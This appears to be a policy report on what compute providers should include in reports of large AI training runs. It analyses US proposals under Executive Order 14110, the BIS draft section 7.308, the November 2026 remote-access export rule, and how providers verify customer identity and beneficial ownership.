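# What compute-provider reports on large AI training runs should contain

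## Compute providers, large training runs and what it means to attest

A compute provider is a company that supplies large amounts of computing power to others, usually as a cloud service, or to its own AI teams. The developer, the organisation that designs and trains an AI model, is often one of its customers. Governments and researchers have proposed that providers notify the authorities when a customer trains a very large model. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for such reports on foreign customers. Early in 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls at the Commerce Department, proposed a rule that listed what a report should contain. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and BIS has since turned to licences. Under its export rule of November 2026, the main tests are how much computing power a data centre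 supplies and where the customers have their headquarters, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale. What a provider should report about a single training run is still debated, and the answer depends on what the provider can know.

### Training runs and their size

A training run is the computation in which a model learns from data. A program passes text, images or other material through the model, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Using the finished model, for example to answer a question, is called inference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) divides a model's life into design, training, enhancement (refinement of a trained model) and deployment, and describes training as the most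 compute-intensive part of development. The computing a run needs depends on the number of weights, the volume of data, how often the developer reuses that data, and the training algorithm.

The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of operations (FLOP), each typically a multiplication or addition of two numbers. The figure 10^26, a one with 26 zeros after it, recurs in regulation. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that reaching it would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100s, then among the most advanced accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of AI), running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a job achieves. The estimate looks high, since an H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 operations a second and about 38,000 of them would reach the total in the same time at that utilisation.

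Governments worry about what a model can do, but nobody can test a model before it exists, so they use the size of the training run as a stand-in for capability and risk. A threshold of 10^26 operations has emerged as a standard trigger for additional scrutiny, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Executive Order 14110 applied that threshold to developers, along with a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Such thresholds exempt smaller runs, and governments can apply them before a run starts, in time to ask for an audit.

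A training-compute threshold is still a crude test, because developers can build a highly capable model without crossing it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways to do so: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse components of existing models, expand an existing model, or spend far more computing on inference, which needs no extra training. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that samples many answers or reasons at length. Ansari concludes that a training threshold works as a first screen but not as a complete regime. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training runs grow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites earlier work showing that training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, the largest runs grow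 tenfold in about twenty months.

When a provider reports a run because it is large, the government learns of a run worth a closer look. Neither a report nor the absence of one establishes whether a model is dangerous. The threshold is practical for provider reporting because it counts compute, which providers sell.

### Who the provider is

Developers get computing power in three main ways, and the provider's position differs in each.

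Many AI developers rent computing power from a cloud company, which is then the compute provider. The developer orders accelerators over the internet, either on demand for hours or reserved for weeks or months. The provider commonly bills by the chip-hour, which is one accelerator allocated to a customer for one hour. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most AI development took place on rented chips, and that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud held most of the data centres outside China that could train large models.

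A developer with heavier needs may lease a dedicated cluster, which is a group of accelerators that are networked closely enough to work on one job and that no other customer shares. The provider is then the company that owns and operates the cluster. The two firms often have a close relationship, and Heim and colleagues pointed in 2024 to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. A provider in such a relationship probably knows more about the customer's plans than an ordinary cloud company would, and it has a larger commercial stake in the customer's success.

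*What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about their models, counts a developer that owns its cluster as the compute provider, and allows for national supercomputers as providers too. Heim and colleagues also count firms such as Meta, which supply computing mainly to their own teams, because otherwise an AI company could avoid a reporting duty by labelling its usage internal. They exclude services that sell access to ready-made models, because those services don't give customers machines to train on.

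A provider's customer may be a reseller that sells the capacity on to the developer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's law firm alert *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) raises the same difficulty about the November rule, under which data-centre operators may have to learn who their customers' customers are. A developer may also split one run among several providers, each of which sees only part of it. Rahman reports that recent methods for distributed training have made large runs on scattered hardware more feasible, though developers still prefer to concentrate their hardware in large clusters.

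### Why ask the provider as well as the developer

A developer knows far more about its own training run than any provider does, but a government that asks only the developer has only the developer's word. Ansari finds that the regimes in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on self-reported compute figures, and that none established an independent technical means of checking them. A provider is a second source. It keeps records for billing, whatever the developer tells the government, so there are orders and invoices even for a run the developer doesn't report. The provider also has information early, because a customer has to ask for tens of thousands of linked accelerators before it can train anything on them. However, a provider with a financial stake in its customer's success has less reason to volunteer awkward facts. Where the developer owns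 the cluster, one company files both reports, and the government gains at most a second set of internal records to inspect.

### Keeping records, reporting them and verifying them

Proposals for compute providers often run three activities together. Heim and colleagues separate them, and the separation matters for everything that follows.

Record keeping means collecting and storing information about customers and their use of the infrastructure. Providers already do a good deal of it for billing, maintenance, fraud detection and tax. It requires no judgement about what the customer is doing.

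Reporting means giving some of that information to a government. A provider can keep records for years without reporting any of them, and Heim and colleagues suggest that in many cases it should release them only in response to a legal demand such as a warrant. They think regulators may want an exception for large training runs, which providers would have to report without waiting for a demand. Sastry and colleagues cite a similar duty in the United States, where a business must file a tax form when it receives more than $10,000 in cash in a transaction.

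Verification means actively checking whether something is true. Suppose a customer declares that it used its accelerators to train several small models, none of them over the threshold. A provider keeps a record if it files the declaration and makes a report if it forwards it, but it verifies the declaration only if it compares it with how the cluster was used. Heim and colleagues judge it likely feasible for a provider to confirm a customer's identity and recognise large-scale training, and feasible to estimate the number of operations. They find that a provider currently cannot check which data a customer trained on, or which safety tests it ran, without looking at the customer's code or data.

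Their survey of what providers hold draws on published privacy policies and on conversations with providers, including six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024. The sample is small and the companies are describing themselves, but a provider could hardly do business without most of the items.

| Information | Does the provider hold it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
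| Hardware ordered and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly, if at all |
| Power draw and network traffic of the cluster | Yes, for maintenance | To some extent, probably with a loss of performance |
| Activity of individual accelerators and their memory | Some providers do | To some extent, probably with a loss of performance |
| Code, training data and settings | Normally no | The provider has only the customer's account |

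### Record, estimate or statement

To attest is to state formally that something is true, based on one's own knowledge and with liability if it is false. A company officer who signs a report attests to its contents. How far readers can rely on the signature depends on how the company learned each item, and the items in a training-run report come from very different sources.

A provider record is a field that a compute provider can fill from its own contracts, invoices, logs or buildings. Similarly, a baker's landlord can swear to the amounts and months of rent because they have a copy of every invoice.

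The landlord also has an electricity meter for the workshop. From its readings and the ovens' power rating, he can work out roughly how many hours the baker baked last month. The meter does not separate the ovens from the lights and the refrigerator, so to be honest he has to explain his method and give a range. This is a provider estimate, and the landlord can vouch for the readings and that he did the calculation correctly, but not for an exact number of hours. A rule that demanded an exact number would push him into false precision.

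A customer statement is a field that the provider can only copy from what its customer told it. The provider is like a landlord whose tenant, a baker, wrote in the lease that the bread was for local schools. The landlord can copy out that line, but he doesn't know whether it is true.

A provider can truthfully attest that a customer described its model as a tool for drug discovery on a certain date, even if the customer lied. But if the form has a box marked "intended use" and a single signature at the bottom, the provider appears to have attested to the use itself. The wording of a field therefore matters as much as its subject. One heading can also cover more than one kind of field. A customer's name may be something the provider has checked or, for an unchecked account, only what somebody typed into a form.

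A field's classification can change. Once a provider has compared a customer's declaration with network and power data, it can offer its own estimate where it previously had only the declaration. Technology may also reclassify some fields. Some processors can now run a customer's job in a sealed environment and produce proof of a particular property of that job without exposing the code or data. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers might use this to prove, for instance, that they ran a given safety test, but note that nobody has yet fully validated the technique in production. For now, fields are classified by what a provider can ordinarily know.

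### The minimal and the richer report

A minimal report contains the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, and the dates and location of the run. By submitting it, the provider also implicitly claims that the job was a training run and not, for example, months of inference for a popular product. A more detailed report adds the cluster's configuration, the model's intended use, and the safety and security measures around the model.

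The extra fields are attractive because they cover more of what a government cares about. An official who learns that a company used 10^26 operations in a certain place between March and June still does not know what the model is for or whether anyone has guarded its weights against theft. The developer knows these things first-hand, but the provider mostly does not. More detail also makes a leak more harmful. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator collecting information on large training runs would become a uniquely attractive target for commercial and state espionage, and that staff who moved between the regulator and competing firms could carry valuable secrets.

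So for each field, the drafter of a reporting rule has to ask which of the three kinds it is and how good the provider's information can be. It is harder to say what a government gains by collecting fields that the provider cannot vouch for, when it could instead ask the developer, who would be accountable for the accuracy of the answer.

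## The report contents that governments have written so far

The most detailed drafts of a provider's report come from the United States. The first version listed two items, and within three months the Commerce Department proposed a much longer list.

### The floor in Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2(c) of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to propose a reporting duty for American cloud companies. The duty would apply whenever a foreign person dealt with such a company to train a large AI model that could be useful in cyberattacks. Each report had to include at least the foreign person's identity and the existence of a training run that met the order's criteria. The order left any further contents to the Secretary of Commerce.

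The order also set interim criteria until the Department wrote its own. A model met them if its training took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster in a single data centre with a peak speed of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days, though a real run takes several times longer.

An official who received only these two items would know whom to question but little else. Both items suit a provider, though, because Heim and colleagues think it can probably establish them itself. The larger gap was in coverage, since section 4.2(c) applied only to foreign customers. An American developer that rented the same cluster came under section 4.2(a), which required the developer itself to report.

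### The trigger in proposed section 7.308

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its draft rule on 29 January 2024. The preamble, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), traces the proposal to two orders. Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, which dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers and quickly move to new ones, is the source of the duty to verify foreign customers' identities. The training-run report comes from the 2023 order. BIS proposed to put the report requirement in section 7.308 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, has an unofficial copy of the wording in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024).

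The duty to report applies to any American person or company that offers "infrastructure as a service", meaning processing, storage or networks on which customers run software they choose. The definition includes free trials and whole machines dedicated to one customer. A provider must report whenever it has "knowledge" of a "covered transaction", and BIS defined both terms broadly.

A transaction is any transfer of value, proposed or completed. It is covered if it is by, for or on behalf of a foreign person and "results or could result" in the training of a model that meets certain technical conditions. BIS meant to publish those conditions separately, in interpretive rules, so the proposed section contains no number of operations. It does contain four examples:

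- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a qualifying model on an American provider's machines.
- An American provider invests in a foreign company and pays part of the investment in computing credits, with reason to believe that the company will spend them on such a model.
- An American company agrees to train a smaller model for a foreign client, and changes made during training give it reason to believe that the model will qualify after all. The deal becomes reportable at that point.
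- An American company trains a qualifying model for a foreign client on equipment in a building that belongs to a third company. The company doing the training reports it, and the owner of the building does not.

"Knowledge" has the same meaning as in American export law, where it includes awareness that an event is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. The export regulations also infer awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. A provider therefore has to report before it is certain, and it can't avoid that duty by choosing not to investigate.

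The order required providers to report, at a minimum, the existence of a training run, whereas under section 7.308 they report a deal that could lead to one. The report has no field for stating that training has begun, so an official who counted the reports would include runs that might never take place.

### The contents, item by item

The preamble's introduction repeats the order's two items and adds that the regulation may specify others. The proposed section then specifies a good many.

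| Item | What the provider must supply | Likely origin of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Legal name or all business names, addresses, email, telephone, place of incorporation, owners up to the ultimate beneficial owner | Account file |
| Payment | Card, account or wallet numbers, customer and transaction identifiers, any other source of payment | Billing records |
| Access | IP addresses used for access or administration, with the date and time of each use | Access logs |
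| Size | Estimated number of operations | Provider's calculation or customer's plan |
| Dates | Anticipated start and completion | Contract or customer's plan |
| Training practices | The model of the main accelerator; BIS names no other practice | Equipment inventory; customer for anything else |
| Protection of weights | Policies and procedures for storing trained weights securely and controlling access to them | Depends on whose policies BIS meant |
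| Security incidents | Events of the last four years that led to unauthorised access to weights or source code, or to "other damages of major concern" | Depends on whose incidents BIS meant |

The identity, payment and access items nearly duplicate a list in section 7.302 of the same proposal. That section would require a provider to collect the information before opening an account for any foreign customer, verify the customer's identity, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. A provider that complied would already have most of this half of the report on file. For some companies, most of the work would be collecting the information. Respondents to an earlier consultation that BIS opened in 2021 said that providers had no uniform set of data they collected from new customers, although most required an email address and a means of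 payment.

The access item could still require a lot of data. Taken literally, it covers a time-stamped entry for every login and administrative action over the life of an account. BIS narrowed it to entries that relate to verifying who owns or controls the account, but the provider must judge which entries do.

Foreign companies must also report where the training request originates, which is the location of the customer's offices or staff. Section 7.308 has no field for the data centre where the run takes place, which is an odd omission because the provider knows that location better than almost anything else in the report.

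To gauge the size of the run, BIS wanted the estimated number of operations "used in the training run". The past tense suits a finished run, but the report is due shortly after the deal, when the customer may not have started training, so in practice the provider would be forecasting. BIS called the dates "anticipated" and should have described the operations the same way.

The item on training practices seems to have its words out of order in AGORA's copy. It covers "the model of the primary AI used in the training run accelerators", which presumably means the model of the main accelerator, such as the H100. The term "training practices" is open-ended and could include the training data, the algorithm or the settings of the run, none of which a provider normally sees.

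The accelerator's model alone does not help an official much to check an estimate of operations. The official would need to multiply the number of accelerators by their peak speed, utilisation and running time. A report under section 7.308 gives the model, which determines the peak speed, and the dates, which roughly determine the running time, but it omits the number of accelerators and the utilisation. The official could not recalculate the provider's figure from the report, and would have to trust it or ask for more information.

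### Whose security practices?

The two security items are the most ambiguous in the proposal, because BIS did not specify whose policies and incidents a provider should describe. They appear under the heading "Information about the training run", which suggests the customer's, since the customer trains the model and normally controls its weights. But BIS may have meant the provider's, because the provider files the report and may also store the weights on its own disks.

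If BIS meant the customer, the provider has to ask the customer for its security policies and copy them into the report. It must also list four years of incidents, a period that may begin before the two companies had any dealings. A customer whose model weights were stolen has a strong reason not to disclose the theft, and the provider has no independent way to find out.

If BIS meant the provider, the provider could answer from its own records and vouch for the answers. But the answers would be much the same in every report it filed, whoever the customer was, so readers would learn little about the run. A provider that had once let an intruder reach one customer's weights would also have to disclose this in its reports about all its other customers for four years.

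A third possibility is that BIS wanted both sets of practices. That would make sense, since a thief can reach the weights through either company, but the form would then need two answers. Two providers who read the item differently could each file a report they thought was complete, and an official would then be comparing different sets of practices.

The initial report does not cover the model's intended use or any tests of its safety. BIS could obtain such information later, since it reserved the right to request anything about activities or risks that raised national security concerns. The list in section 7.308 is therefore a minimum for the initial report, and a provider could not tell from it what else BIS might request.

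### Deadlines, corrections and resellers

The provider must file its initial report within 15 calendar days of a covered transaction "occurring" or of having knowledge that one has occurred. BIS did not specify which date governs when they differ. The knowledge date is the more sensible reading because the duty to report depends on knowledge.

If BIS asks for additional information, the provider has 15 days to answer in a follow-up report. If the provider learns that a report was "inaccurate when filed", it has 15 days from then to file a corrected one.

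The words "when filed" matter for a forecast. Suppose that a provider estimates in March, from the capacity its customer has reserved, that a run will take 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The customer extends the job, and by August it has used 3 × 10^26. The March estimate was fair at the time, so the provider can argue that it has nothing to correct. BIS included no closing report with actual figures and dates, so it would learn the run's real size only if it asked, and it would have no particular reason to ask about a run whose estimate was modest. The same applies if the customer cancels the run.

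An American provider must require its foreign resellers to report covered transactions, again within 15 days, and must forward each report to the Department within 30 days of the transaction. Under the 2023 order, a provider may not let a foreign reseller offer its products unless the reseller submits these reports. An American reseller counts as a provider under the definition and files its own reports.

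The reporting deadlines for foreign resellers and their providers conflict. The reseller's 15 days may start when it gains knowledge of what its customer is doing, but the provider's 30 days always start with the transaction. A reseller that gains this knowledge on the fortieth day after the transaction can still report on time, but the provider will already be ten days late even if it forwards the report the same day. A final rule could have fixed this by counting both deadlines from the date of knowledge.

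### "True, correct, and complete"

Anyone who files a report under section 7.308 must certify that it is "true, correct, and complete". The certification covers the whole report without a qualification such as "to the best of my knowledge", although the items come from records, forecasts and other people's statements.

The clause requires more certainty than the rest of the proposal does, even about the customer's name. A provider meets its duty under section 7.302 once its checks let it form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. That belief can be wrong, for example because the customer's documents were good forgeries, so a careful provider could comply fully with the identification rules and still certify false information.

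For the estimated operations, the draft requires no method and no margin of error, so the certification attaches to a bare number.

A provider would find it hardest to certify a report as "complete" on security incidents. If BIS meant the customer's incidents, the provider would be certifying that the customer has told it about every theft of weights or source code in four years. When a foreign reseller is involved, the developer tells the reseller, the reseller writes the report, and the American provider files it with the Department. The provider would then be certifying the reseller's account of what the developer said, without having observed the incidents itself.

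The argument for the clause is that a strict certificate makes companies careful, and that BIS allowed for honest mistakes by providing for corrected reports. But the draft doesn't state that a timely correction excuses an error in the original certificate. A cautious provider would probably press its customers for signed declarations and attach them to its report. These might be worth having, but they would make customers answerable to the provider by contract without making the provider better informed.

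BIS could have fixed most of this without rewriting the section, because it had reserved the power to prescribe the forms and instructions. A form could have let a provider mark each answer as its own record, its own estimate or a statement by the customer.

### The September 2024 proposal

In September 2024, BIS proposed a separate reporting rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*, to carry out section 4.2(a) of the order. The proposal put the reporting duty on companies that train models and companies that own very large clusters.

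| | Section 7.308 (January 2024) | September 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | American cloud provider | American developer or cluster owner |
| Whose activity | A foreign customer's | The filer's own |
| Trigger | A deal that could lead to the training of a covered model | A training run above 10^26 operations, or a cluster with a peak above 10^20 operations a second and links faster than 300 gigabits a second |
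| Frequency | Within 15 days of each deal | Every quarter, including plans for the next six months |
| Procedure | A fixed list of items, then requests for more | A short notice, then answers to BIS's questions within 30 days |
| Legal basis | Emergency economic powers | Defense Production Act |

In the September proposal, BIS set out four topics for its questions: training activities and the protection of the training process; who owns and holds the model's weights and how they guard them; the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm; and other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security. These topics are broader than anything in section 7.308, and the filer is much better placed to answer, because a developer knows how it stores its weights and what its testers found. There is also no longer any doubt about whose security practices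 BIS meant, because the developer reports on its own.

Quarterly filing also lets a developer that has underestimated a run correct the estimate in the next quarter's report, whereas a provider under section 7.308 files once and waits to hear from BIS. With quarterly filing, BIS might get its first notice some weeks later, although the six-month look-ahead should usually make up for that.

The September proposal would also have required a cloud company with a large enough cluster to file, but only as the cluster's owner. Its notice would have covered the cluster and not what customers did with it. Together, the two proposals would have given BIS providers' reports on foreign customers' runs and developers' reports on American runs. If an American developer rented its machines, no provider would have confirmed its figures unless BIS asked the cluster's owner. Because American companies train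 many of the largest models, this would have been a considerable gap in BIS's ability to check developers' reports.

### What became of the proposals

BIS had finalised neither proposal when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind both sets of training reports. The revocation did not affect the 2021 order on identifying foreign cloud customers, so the first half of the January 2024 proposal kept its legal basis. A March 2025 copy of AGORA still listed the whole document as proposed.

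The next major rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026), amends ten parts of Title 15. All ten belong to the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS uses to control exports of sensitive goods. The rule does not amend part 7, where section 7.308 would have stood, or part 702, where BIS had proposed to put the quarterly reports, so it revived neither the section nor the reports.

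### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The new rule closes a gap in the chip controls. American law already restricted exports of advanced chips to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other countries, but such a company could rent the same chips in a third country's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), stating that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release. Federal rules now use the term "Super Intelligence" for artificial intelligence, following a later executive order.

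The BIS rule on remote access to GPUs is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS collects comments. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and the comment period runs until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Its central provision, section 744.24, requires a supplier to get a licence to ship advanced chips, or servers that contain them, if the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that gives restricted companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), BIS's standard rating of a chip's computing power, added up across all the chips involved. Restricted companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

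If a data centre starts to supply restricted companies above the threshold after its chips are delivered, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and whoever possesses the chips needs a licence even if the chips have not moved. Data centres that already served such companies must hold a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue doing so, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that applying by then is not enough.

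Training matters much less here than in section 7.308. BIS justified the threshold by saying that computing power on this scale can be used for "training or running" advanced models, so a data centre doesn't need to work out which its customer is doing. The test is how much computing capacity restricted companies can access, whether or not they use it for a large run. A single training run doesn't trigger a notice, and BIS learns about a customer mainly when someone applies for a licence or discloses a violation.

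The duty to check customers is stricter than in the 2024 draft. Suppliers should obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including whether restricted persons own or control any of them, according to *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026). The checks can extend to the customers' own customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Section 7.308 uses the same definition of knowledge but has no such presumption, so a provider that asked its customers few questions ran less risk under it.

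The rule does create two reporting duties, both for hardware suppliers. One comes with a further licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports, which WilmerHale describe as containing detailed product information. The exemption depends on the product and the recipient, and suppliers file as they ship, typically before anyone has used the chips for training.

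The other duty concerns commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to rank products or posts. A data centre may supply restricted companies with computing for such systems without a licence if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting, and the exception does not cover systems that generate new content.

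Of the reports in the November rule, this one is closest to the "intended use" field that some people want in a training-run report, and it has the same weakness. A chip exporter can record what the data centre told it about a restricted company's software, but it cannot see which jobs the company runs, and the same accelerators can rank videos or train a language model.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The Remote Access Security Act, which would extend BIS's authority to remote access, had not become law when the rule came out, and WilmerHale doubts that the existing statute supports the whole rule. If a court agreed, it could strike down parts of the licensing scheme, and the reports required for exemptions would then lose their purpose.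 A training-run report based on emergency powers, as BIS proposed in 2024, would avoid this problem, but it would need a new order or statute.

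## Customer identity

The identity field in the 2024 proposal covers about seven pieces of information, from the customer's legal name to the internet addresses its staff log in from. A provider can check some of these against a public register in minutes. For others, especially who controls the customer, it relies heavily on what the customer chooses to disclose.

### What a provider collects and how it checks

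Section 7.302 of the 2024 proposal would have required each American provider to write and follow a customer identification programme, a set of procedures for collecting and verifying identity details. Banks already run such programmes. A provider would have collected details from every customer but verified only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control a customer). But according to Steptoe's *Commerce proposes significant new regulations on AI training and IaaS providers*, a law firm briefing, the full programme applies unless the provider can determine that the customer and all its beneficial owners are American.

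According to Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024), a company must give its name, owners, place of incorporation and principal place of business.

Each programme must state whether the provider will use documentary checks, non-documentary checks or both. In a documentary check, the provider inspects a document such as a certificate of incorporation or a director's passport. In a non-documentary check, it compares the customer's answers with a source the customer does not control, such as a government company register, or contacts the customer using contact details it found independently. BIS left the choice of methods to the provider, so the checks in this table are examples of what a programme could contain.

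| Detail | Where the provider gets it | Possible check | What the provider can vouch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal name and place of incorporation | Contract | Certificate of incorporation, company register | That a company with this name exists and signed |
| Address | Contract, invoices | Company register, visit to the office | The registered office; with more work, where staff are based |
| Beneficial owners | Customer's declaration | Passports, share register | That the named people exist |
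| Means and source of payment | Billing records | Name on the paying account | Which account paid |
| Email and telephone | Account file | A message or call that the customer answers | That the contact details work |
| Access logs | Provider's own systems | Comparison with the customer's stated locations | Which IP address connected, and when |

A company register confirms that a company exists, but not that the person opening the account works for it. An impostor could copy a real company's details from the register. The provider also has to check that the person has authority to sign, for instance by calling the company's registered office. Impersonation is much less likely in a contract for tens of thousands of accelerators, which the two companies' lawyers usually negotiate over weeks.

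A report with a single line for "address" could omit the address that matters most, because a developer may be incorporated in one country, run from a second and employ its engineers in a third. Export law now gives most weight to the headquarters of the ultimate parent, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this holds even if the recipient is located elsewhere, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* (2026).

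Payment and access details are useful mainly for checking the other answers. Steptoe points out that the identification rules for banks require neither. If a company in Ireland rents the cluster, a company in Dubai pays for it and most of the logins come from a third country, the provider has a good reason to ask questions. The provider can confirm the payments and logins, but it can only infer who was behind them. The pattern doesn't prove that the Irish company is a front, since groups often pay through a treasury subsidiary and remote staff often connect through a private network that hides their location.

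BIS decided against requiring national identification numbers because it considered checking them unduly burdensome and unnecessary for verifying identity. It wanted providers to record the evidence the customer supplied, the methods and results of each check, and how they resolved any substantive discrepancy. With these records, a company officer can attest that a particular check was made on a particular date.

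The programme must also specify what happens when verification fails. The provider might refuse to open the account, monitor it more closely while retrying verification, or eventually close it. In an annual certificate, the provider would tell the Department how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer that year and what it did in each case.

### Who controls the customer

BIS defined a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or who owns or controls at least 25% of it. This definition is awkward to apply to companies that train large models.

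Suppose five investors each own 20% of a developer. None reaches the 25% threshold, so the provider has to decide who has "substantial control", a term on which BIS was still asking for comments. The provider could name the chief executive, but an investor with a veto over major decisions may qualify just as well.

The ownership percentage can depend on how indirect ownership is counted. If a woman owns 60% of a holding company that owns 40% of the developer, her economic share is 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%, just below the 25% threshold. But she controls the holding company and therefore its whole 40% stake, which puts her well above the threshold. The comparable Treasury definition for American companies covers ownership "directly or indirectly", but BIS left those words out of the definition in its preamble. Two careful providers could therefore report different owners for the same customer.

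Both examples assume that the customer answers honestly. A dishonest customer could register its shares in the name of a nominee, who holds them for somebody else under a private agreement. The provider could then check the nominee's passport against the share register and record a match. Banks have had this problem for years. The banking section of *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) notes that the Treasury's financial-crime unit has struggled with shell companies that hide illicit activity.

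The "ultimate parent" test in current export rules is separate from beneficial ownership, because a parent is a company and a beneficial owner under the 2024 definition is a person. A developer could have a Chinese citizen as a 40% owner and no parent company. A useful report would include the developer's beneficial owners, its ultimate parent, and the location of the parent's headquarters.

Any statement about ownership also needs a date, because owners can change during a training run. A run can last for months, and a developer might close a funding round in the middle of it. The National Law Review reported that the proposed programme would have required customers to tell the provider when they added beneficial owners, and providers to re-verify periodically.

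### How far providers check large customers now

When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, American cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced AI computing. BIS believed that many providers already collected most of the details on its list, but little public evidence shows how thoroughly they investigate who owns a customer that wants a whole cluster.

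Providers could probably find out who owns their large customers without much trouble. Egan and Heim expect a large customer to have its ownership details ready, because its bank has already asked for them, and a provider can borrow screening methods and expertise from the financial sector.

Their proposal would give providers more to do than section 7.302, but for far fewer customers. It applies only above a threshold of computing power, which they suggest setting around the amount used to train the leading models of 2023. A provider would track each customer's accumulated use and complete the checks before the customer reached the threshold. For each such customer, it would:

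- collect proof of incorporation, the registered address, the company's constitution, a tax number or similar identifier, and lists of directors and senior managers;
- record the date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number of key personnel and every beneficial owner;
- compare these details with domestic and foreign government registers;
- ask about the purpose of the computing and, where relevant, about anyone to whom the customer sublets it;
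- report customers that match a "high-risk" profile, for example because they are on a sanctions list or the source of their funding is unclear.

BIS reached the opposite conclusion from Egan and Heim about identification numbers, largely because their proposals differed in scope. BIS was writing rules for every foreign account, including free trials, at an estimated 25 or more American providers and potentially many resellers. Egan and Heim expected only a handful of models to qualify at first, and cited an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. A few more passport checks would add almost nothing to a cost of that size.

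Some of the high-risk factors are harder to justify. One is that a director is currently affiliated with a research institution in a country of concern, which would describe many ordinary academics. Another is that a customer has "strong links" to such a country. A provider can report a director's affiliation but has no special ability to judge whether that affiliation is dangerous, and a company that fears penalties will tend to report too many people. It would be better for providers to report the facts and for officials to draw up the risk profile.

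Additional details would make it harder to invent a customer, and a tax number that matches the register is good evidence that the company is real. They would do less to expose a nominee, who can provide a genuine birth date and passport. Egan and Heim's suggestion that a customer should explain unclear funding or lose access is probably more useful against nominees, because funding is harder to disguise than a shareholder list.

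### A reseller between the provider and the developer

When a provider sells through a reseller, its contract is with the reseller, so its files may list only the reseller as the customer. Under the 2024 proposal, a foreign reseller would have needed an identification programme that met the same minimum standards as the provider's own. The provider would have had ten days to give BIS a copy of that programme on request. It would also have had to end the relationship within 30 days of receiving evidence that the reseller was not following the programme.

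These duties would give the provider some knowledge of how the reseller works. The provider could attest that it had read the reseller's programme and that the reseller had named a certain developer. To attest that the reseller had carried out the checks on that developer, the provider would also need to inspect the file.

A longer chain of resellers is harder to cover. BIS describes a "foreign reseller" in one passage of the preamble as having an account with an American provider, but a definition elsewhere mentions only "an IaaS account", an account for rented infrastructure. Under the first description, a second reseller that buys from the first may fall outside the duty. Defining a reseller as any company that sells the capacity on would avoid this, but a government would still need a way to reach resellers abroad.

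American export rules have recently started to require more information about a customer's customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) changed how the bureau reviews licence applications to export the Nvidia H200 and chips of similar performance to China. The bureau used to presume that it would refuse these applications. It now considers them case by case if the exporter supplies certain information, including a list of intended remote end users who will rent the chips as infrastructure.

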